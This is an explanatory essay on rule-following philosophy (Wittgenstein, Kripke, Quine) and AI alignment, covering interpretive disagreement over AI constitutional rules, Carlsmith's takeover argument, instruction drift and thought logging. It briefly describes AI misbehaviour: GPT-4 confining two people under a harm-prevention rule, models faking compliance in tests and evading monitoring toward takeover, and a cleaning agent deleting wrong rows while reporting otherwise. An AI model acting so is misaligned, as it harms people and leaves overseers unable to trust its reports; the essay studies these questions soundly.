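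To measure how often readings diverge, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles and had five open models judge whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

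They scored disagreement with a measure called entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters judge that an answer complies, its entropy is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly.

Courts limit disagreement partly through shared methods of interpretation. Textualists, for example, keep closely to the words of a law, while purposivists consider its purpose. He and colleagues wrote twelve such strategies as prompts and applied them to the five rules that had divided the panel most. For each rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy to follow. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

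Legislatures and government agencies can also rewrite an unclear rule. He and colleagues had a language model propose small revisions and looked for versions that reduced disagreement among twelve interpreters, each the same model prompted with a different strategy. One original rule, which required answers to "minimize overall threats to humanity", had an average entropy of 0.413, about what an eleven-to-one split in every conversation would give. Revising it to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered the entropy to 0.033. Entropy for the other four rules started between 0.265 and 0.345 and fell below 0.1.

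These improvements in consistency are large, but some of them may come from changing what the rule requires. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revised version prohibits answers that "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe complies with the revised rule but, on a strict reading, violates the original because it does nothing to oppose cruelty. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, He and colleagues acknowledge that revisions can change a rule's meaning and that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's writers intended.

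The same problem arose with the coding models that wrote ten identical wrong programs. Even if correctness depends on agreement within a community, as in Kripke's sceptical solution, twelve prompted copies of one model hardly count as a community.

### Behaviour that almost every reading forbids

Some misbehaviour is wrong on any reading a sensible person would consider. The cleaning agent may be unsure what counts as a duplicate, but neither reading allows it to wipe the whole database or publish the customers' details, so it can tell that it mustn't do these things without knowing which reading the owner intended.

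In discussing the gravest risks from AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that killing people, sabotaging research, evading human monitoring and taking over the world would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. He assumes that the system follows instructions as we expect a human assistant to, with attention to what the speaker probably meant. An assistant asked to prevent cancer doesn't think killing everyone is an acceptable way to do it. Carlsmith therefore thinks that ruling out such behaviour may take little more than adding "no, seriously, do not kill all humans". He expects that an AI that takes over the world will have disobeyed its instructions.

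He makes two exceptions. Complicated instructions may require trade-offs between conflicting values, and it can be hard to foresee everything they would permit. Some kinds of manipulation and deception are also hard to identify, even for a system trying to avoid them. He hopes that trustworthy AI systems could help with the first problem by checking instructions against a very wide range of scenarios.

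The case of the couple in the lift suggests that the first exception is important. GPT-4 was following a law against harming humans, and the law's clause about inaction gave it a reason to confine two people. Carlsmith's argument is therefore more convincing for instructions that forbid specific acts than for ones that set a broad goal, such as reducing risks to humanity.

The most serious objection is that, although all reasonable readings of an ordinary instruction forbid a takeover, the system may not act on any of them. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses a version of this objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training leaves an AI with strange drives that happened to produce good behaviour during training, and that the same drives could have catastrophic results in a more powerful system or in unfamiliar circumstances.

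Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, replies that an AI can be quite strange and still be safe. An image classifier can be fooled by pictures that wouldn't fool a person and still be reliable enough to use, even on images unlike those in its training. Similarly, an AI needs to refuse dangerous options in the situations it actually meets, which doesn't require it to share all our concepts or values. But he concedes that strange motivations would make its behaviour harder to predict, and that it might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions just fail to cover. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such systems once they are smarter than people.

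This objection doesn't refute Carlsmith's claim about instructions, but it shows how limited the claim is. He presents good instructions as the last and easiest of four steps. Before that, developers have to get a system to follow instructions in safe tests, make sure it isn't faking, and make sure it keeps following them when it has a real opportunity to do harm. He thinks all three could fail.

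The one-in-a-million figure for the midnight reading was an estimate of how likely the owner was to have meant it. How likely a model is to act on a bizarre reading depends on the model's inductive bias. This can be hard to guess, as it was when models trained on insecure code went on to praise Nazis. Developers can test for it, but Carlsmith's central worry is that they can't safely run the most important test, which would give the system a real chance to take control.

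## Arguments that AI alignment is a rule-following problem

Other writers share Carlsmith's worry without relying on Kripke. They trace the difficulty of *alignment*, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, to Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. They think an instruction can fail even in everyday cases, because no instruction determines how it should be followed.

The fullest argument comes from philosophers who study Wittgenstein's later writings about mathematics. They count a machine as aligned if it behaves as people expect. A pocket calculator that divides when someone wants it to add is therefore misaligned, whether or not it has goals or values.

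Their first premise is that rules never determine their own use. In his 1939 lectures, Wittgenstein discussed an order both to leave the room and not to leave it. People who hear it don't know what to do, which he attributed to a lack of training rather than to logic. A group of friends could use the order to tell someone to stay in her seat and daydream. Likewise, the philosophers say that we all answer 6 to 3 + 3 because we had similar training, and that different training could have led to a different practice.

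The second premise is that people agree so often because they share a culture, many belong to the same social groups within it, and their psychologies partly overlap. The third is that machines lack this background. They apply formal rules to symbols, so a fact about culture can affect the result only if someone has encoded it in further symbols.

The philosophers conclude that clarifying instructions can't solve alignment on its own. Suppose a user tells a machine to pack oranges as tightly as possible, and it crushes them. The user can forbid crushing, but the machine might then peel them, and the user can't list every exception in advance. More careful programming helps but doesn't eliminate the problem, because even proficient programmers make different kinds of mistakes depending on their personalities.

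They therefore recommend training machines on practice as well as on instructions. A machine could watch people who understand one another carry out instructions in many settings, and be given information about each person's temperament, social groups and culture. It could also carry out instructions itself while trainers judge only whether the result is satisfactory. Or developers could build separate systems for different kinds of user. The cleaning agent might then learn that a family dentist would keep rows with the same email address, because patients often share one, while a newsletter publisher would delete them.

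### What the advice depends on

"Rules never determine their own use" could express Kripke's doubt, or the weaker point that words and examples leave room for several uses and people with a shared background usually settle on the same one. The oranges example requires only the weaker point. Everyone knows why crushed oranges are no good, and the owner didn't mention it. The difference between the dentist and the publisher is also an ordinary fact, which either of them could explain.

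The philosophers aren't sceptics about meaning, although the remarks about 3 + 3 sound more like Kripke. They think a trained practice determines the correct use of a rule, which is closer to Kripke's solution than to the sceptical problem he raises.

Kripke's doubt would undermine their advice. If Jones's past sums leave it open whether she meant plus, then any number of cleaned tables leave it open which rule the staff were following. The philosophers can reply that training works by producing shared reactions, not by supplying an interpretation, as Wittgenstein thought it did for people. One might accept this account of people but object that, for a machine, it makes everything depend on how that machine reacts to its examples. That is a question about inductive bias, which only experiments can answer. The philosophers accept that their methods still need testing.

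The third premise is the weakest. A computer carries out exact arithmetic on a network's weights, but that doesn't mean the network treats "duplicate" as a formal symbol with one fixed use. Its weights come from text by many people, whose culture shaped what they wrote. Models often meet requirements that nobody put in the prompt, which would be surprising if they had none of that background. A defender of the premise could answer that the training text *is* the further symbols. In that case machines have some of the background, though unreliably, and developers can measure how much.

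The advice that trainers should give verdicts without explanations also looks doubtful. It is meant to spare the machine from having to interpret an explanation, but the machine has to interpret "satisfactory" too. The trainer may have been pleased because both spouses were still in the table, or because the table got shorter. Teaching by verdicts is also slow, because each one carries at most one bit of information. Singling out one of 1,000 candidate readings therefore takes at least 10 verdicts (2⁹ = 512 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024), while a single sentence might do it. In the experiments on inoculation prompting, one added sentence changed what a model learned from the same answers.

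Even a machine with all of our shared background might not do what we want. For example, the model that wrote "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length had fully understood the request.

Other authors draw stronger conclusions from the same passages in Wittgenstein. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) applies the regress of interpretations to image classifiers, arguing that any rule we found for sorting cats from dogs would need another rule to interpret it, so asking why a system calls one object a cat "seems doomed to failure". This argument confuses two kinds of "why". The regress concerns what makes an application of a rule correct, whereas an engineer wants to know what caused the output. Researchers have partly answered such causal questions, for example by tracing how a model adds 36 and 59.

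*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also misdescribes Quine's indeterminacy of translation, presenting it as a case in which the same sequence of observations can give rise to different internal representations. That is a statistical problem that more observations may solve, whereas Quine's translator still faced a choice between translations after all possible observations.

### Drift under self-interpretation

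*Neo-Pragmatic Framework*, by Michael Sean Case, uses the philosophy to predict that instructions will drift in meaning for an AI system that can modify itself or its strategy. Any AI system has to interpret its instructions, but one that can make these changes also reinterprets its own interpretations. Case calls the resulting drift *philosoplasticity* and thinks it is inevitable. His example is "helpful", which a model interprets through millions of small training updates, then through human feedback, then through conversations with users. Each step shifts the meaning slightly. He contrasts this with an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent's picture of the world changes so much that its goal no longer corresponds to anything in it.

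Write *I*ₜ(*D*) for a system's reading of a directive *D* at time *t*, and *C*ₜ for its capability. One formal version of the claim is that, for some positive ε and δ,

if *C*ₜ₊₁ − *C*ₜ > ε, then ‖*I*ₜ₊₁(*D*) − *I*ₜ(*D*)‖ > δ.

In words, any large enough gain in ability changes the reading by at least a certain amount.

Nothing in Wittgenstein or Quine implies this. Someone could interpret a rule in endless ways, but it doesn't follow that a system will shift from one interpretation to another. Chess programs have gone from weak amateur play to far beyond any human, and they still count the same positions as checkmate. Case could fairly say that programmers wrote down what checkmate is, whereas models learn "helpful" from examples and the word is vague. But then the drift comes from vagueness and retraining, not from interpretation as such.

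The premise also fits badly with the conclusion. Case takes from Quine the claim that there is no fact about what an AI's goals mean across contexts. If that were so, there would be no original meaning for later readings to drift from, and the distance in the formula would be undefined.

Drift is easier to understand if we treat a model's reading of a directive as a set of verdicts. A developer could give two versions of a model the same 1,000 requests and ask which replies would be helpful. If the versions disagree about 80 requests, the distance between their readings is 0.08. Drift in this sense does happen, since updated models have lost habits that their users relied on. But developers had retrained those models between versions, so the losses don't show that systems drift by interpreting themselves. The measured drift for a particular directive might also be close to zero.

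Case proposes accepting drift and designing around it with four groups of AI agents. Optimizers do the work, saboteurs introduce contradictory objectives, parasites exploit the system's resources without destroying it, and arbitrators punish any group that monopolises resources. He estimates that this would take three to five times as much computing as a single agent, and says it needs empirical testing. Some of the design is sensible simply because independent checks help whenever a component might go wrong. But if reinterpretation really did corrupt every rule, that would include the rules the arbitrators enforce.

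### Rules as computations

Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, begin by arguing that machines *can* contain rules, including ethical ones. They assume that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything that is computable in the physical world. They then define a rule as a procedure with gaps:

*R*⟨*h*₁, …, *h*ₘ ; *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ⟩.

The *h*s describe a situation and the *c*s describe a state of affairs that might follow. At least one *h* and one *c* start without a value, and applying the rule means trying to find the missing values. An order is the special case in which every *h* and *c* already has a value. To apply a rule against taking things from a shop without paying, for example, a person first has to recognise that she is in a shop, which may itself involve many smaller rules.

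Ethical rules can in principle be put into a machine, but knowing whether the right ones are there is much harder. Seo and Thorson turn to Wittgenstein to discuss this problem. In his example, a child who has been learning to add 2 continues the series after 1000 with 1004 and 1008, and insists that she is doing what she did before. As Kripke argued about machines, writing the rule as a computer program doesn't help. Seo and Thorson conclude that the standard for following a rule has to be public. If it were private, believing that I was following a rule would be the same as following it, and I could never be mistaken.

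They therefore distinguish *rule-governed* behaviour, like the fall of a rock, from *rule-following*, in which a person can make mistakes and others can point them out. On their account, the language models GPT-3 and Switch-C are only rule-governed, because they learned from a fixed body of text without taking part in a community whose members question and correct one another's usage.

The step from a public standard to continuous participation needs more support. A hermit who learned to add as a child can still make mistakes in addition, even if nobody is there to correct them. Seo and Thorson's better argument is that ethical rules change over time, so a model built from old text may no longer match them. This is true, but the model is then out of date in the way an old legal textbook is, and new training or information can fix it.

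Their criterion also fits newer systems less well. Developers now train models on people's judgements of their answers, and users correct the models in conversation, though the weights usually stay the same until the next round of training. Seo and Thorson explicitly allow for an AI that takes part in a language community.

They add that no snapshot of a system could show whether it follows rules, because this depends on the system's history. On this view, two networks with identical weights but different histories would give the same output to every prompt, even though one might follow rules while the other is merely governed by them. The distinction therefore can't help anyone predict what either network will do.

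### A doubt that covers everyone

These arguments all draw a conclusion about machines from a premise about rules in general. But a doubt that applies equally to a dentist's receptionist and an AI cleaning agent can't be a reason to trust the receptionist over the agent. The Wittgensteinian philosophers partly concede this when they say that people, too, are misaligned with one another until shared training aligns them.

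*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) notes that Kripke's sceptical solution appeals to shared standards of correction, so the solution also leaves ordinary correction in place. An owner who tells the agent to keep married couples is using such a standard, and she can do so without the fact that the sceptic says is missing.

Correction does depend on noticing disagreements. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a user and a model can both use the word "fairness" but apply it by different criteria. If the model revises its answer and gives a specific reason, the user can see how it was using the word. If it just gives in when the user insists, the two appear to agree and the user may not notice the mismatch.

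A good rejoinder to the general reply is that the sceptical solution works only because people react alike. Wittgenstein compared the child who writes 1004 to someone who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. We can correct children because almost none of them are like that. A network has had no childhood, and it may respond to a correction in a way that no child would. If so, its agreement with us so far may be a poor guide to what it will do next. Barman and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting a benchmark with a community that keeps correcting its members. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that meaning needs criteria of correctness that people can check within a shared practice, and that self-contained manipulation of symbols can't provide them. It adds that this doesn't by itself refute language models.

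One possible answer comes from *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which describes agents that learned to signal to one another through reinforcement learning. They began to use particular tokens for their own states, although nobody had given them that rule. The paper argues that the reward for the task supplied a practice in which a signal could be right or wrong. This suggests that regular, checkable use doesn't depend on a human upbringing. But the owner of the table cares about whether the agents would use *our* words as we do, and the paper doesn't show that they would. Two agents could agree perfectly on a code that counts a married couple as one customer.

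The rejoinder succeeds against the general reply because it gives a reason for distrust that applies more to machines than to people. But that reason is about evidence. People have watched countless children learn to count, and they have no comparable record for a new kind of network. So far they have seen, among other things, a model that couldn't add 47 and 48 and models that praised Nazis after being trained on bad code. Testing can extend the record, and the rejoinder loses force for the kinds of cases where a network's reactions turn out to match ours.

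A model that gives in to users makes this harder, since it will seem to share everyone's reactions. Researchers can partly overcome this by having one user insist on an answer and another insist on its opposite, then checking whether the model agrees with both.

### Cases where nobody has a settled response

Sometimes there is no human reaction for a machine to match. Seo and Thorson describe the night in September 1983 when Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had orders to report any apparent launch immediately. He doubted that the warning could have passed 28 or 29 security levels under those circumstances, and reported a malfunction instead. After about 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right about the missiles. It is less clear whether he broke the rule or saw that it didn't apply.

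Hart's lawmakers could take their time filling such a gap, as with the toy car in the park, but Petrov couldn't wait for them. Suppose developers want an AI system to handle a case like his. If the meaning of a rule already settles what to do in every new case, a sufficiently perceptive machine could find the answer before people do, and it makes sense to build one that tries. If the answer depends on what people later agree on, no answer exists yet, and a machine that announces one is helping to make the rule. Its developers then need to decide whether it should have that role.

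Neither view of rules needs to be right about 68 + 57 for this to matter, because a local gap is enough. But the choice between them affects another of Seo and Thorson's worries. An AI that joined our moral discussions could reason far faster than we do and would be easy to copy. Machines might soon dominate the discussion, and ethical rules could shift to reflect their reasoning. Someone who thinks that moral words have meanings independent of agreement could then say that the whole community had gone wrong. A defender of the sceptical solution would find this harder to say, because on that view the only standard for judging a whole community is its own agreement. She could still oppose the change, but she would have to appeal to what people want now, including their objections to the change, rather than to what their words meant.

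### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that, for safety, engineers who look inside a network need to know its beliefs and goals, or some less loaded counterpart of them, and not just which concepts are active. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents a war, it might believe that one has started or have one as its goal. As a long-term aim, he proposes *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar attitudes.

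Chalmers compares this to what philosophers in the 1970s called *radical interpretation*. David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson gave the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. An engineer who has a network's weights is in roughly the position Lewis described. Kripke's sceptic would grant her all that knowledge but say that it doesn't determine an answer. To fill in the log, she needs a *theory of content*, which explains what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

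Suppose that part of the cleaning agent's network becomes active whenever two rows share an email address. In all the agent's training tables, such rows also matched in every other field. On one theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it, so the log would read "these rows share an email address". On another, in the spirit of Millikan, what a state represents depends on its function. Training preserved this state because it helped to reproduce the staff's work, and the staff had deleted those rows because they were identical, so the log could read "these rows are identical".

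When the married couple turns up, the first log shows a true belief and a bad policy for acting on it, while the second shows a false belief. A supervisor who read the first log might teach the agent what to delete, and one who read the second might teach it to compare rows more carefully. So the choice of theory could affect what a supervisor does, at least if she has only the log to go on.

She can often avoid choosing. She can learn what triggers the component and what it does by showing the agent a couple and switching the component on and off, and any label consistent with those results will do. That works for one component, but a log covering millions of internal states has to summarise them, and whoever writes the summaries will apply some theory of content, perhaps without noticing. Chalmers expects terms such as "belief" to need refining for AI. He is willing to say that even a thermostat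 represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a theory of content for AI in 2021. Its central principle, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), is that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. On this view, a model needs no intentions for its "Peano" to refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because most of what it absorbed under that name traces back to him.

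Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share a name. Training text mentions many men called Muhammad, so there may be no dominant source. If there is one, it may be a famous boxer, and the model would then be referring to the boxer when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. This is a convincing objection to the simplest version of the theory. Cappelen and Dever might do better to count the conversation as a source as well as the training data.

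### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the outputs of language models are, strictly speaking, meaningless. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example for the first claim is a woman called Sita, who sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Most people would still say that what she said was false, so her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect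 them to one. The intentions can be implicit, so a child can have them without being able to describe them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second claim by describing how a model handles text. Software breaks the text into fragments, many of which aren't words, and gives each fragment a number. The model learns to predict which fragment comes next. Networks of the same design can learn from proteins or brain scans, and they doubt that anything in a model records that its numbers stand for language. We find the output meaningful because we treat it as if a competent speaker had produced it. They call this *ersatz meaning*, and agree that people can gain knowledge by relying on it.

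Mandelkern and Linzen defend the opposite view, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye set out and try to answer. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she says something false about him, because she picked up the name from people who use it to refer to him. Language models have also learned from words with a history of meaningful use, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this history is enough for the models' words to refer too.

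Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When he calls the aardvark "Napoleon", he isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention might be necessary, but say it would have to be very lightweight and they know of no clear argument that models can't have one.

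The argument against even lightweight intentions is weaker than it looks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. A transformer does start with the same encoding, but it then adjusts that encoding based on the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves and "bat" in a sentence about cricket lead to different internal states. Their more general point, that any set of such states has many possible interpretations, also applies to any pattern of activity in Sita's brain, so it would cast doubt on her as well. They need a theory of content on which her concepts have content and the model's states don't. They sketch one, in which internal units correspond to things and vary systematically with them, but it seems an open question whether a model's states could meet that description.

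Even if a model's words mean something, they might not mean what ours do. *Concept Alignment* (2024) raises this possibility about ChatGPT and uses Quine to argue that fluent English doesn't rule it out. Researchers can look for differences in how a model and a person apply a word. Quine thought there was no fact of the matter about any difference that could never show up in use.

The database carries out the cleaning agent's command and deletes the second spouse's row whether or not the command means anything. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the agent's later message that it removed only exact copies asserts nothing, so the agent hasn't lied and the owner can't take its word for it. They point out that such messages would not count as testimony, and leave open how people manage to learn from them. A record of how often the message has appeared when rows that weren't exact copies were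 also missing would give the owner a reason to rely on it or not. She would be wise to want that record even if the message means what it seems to.
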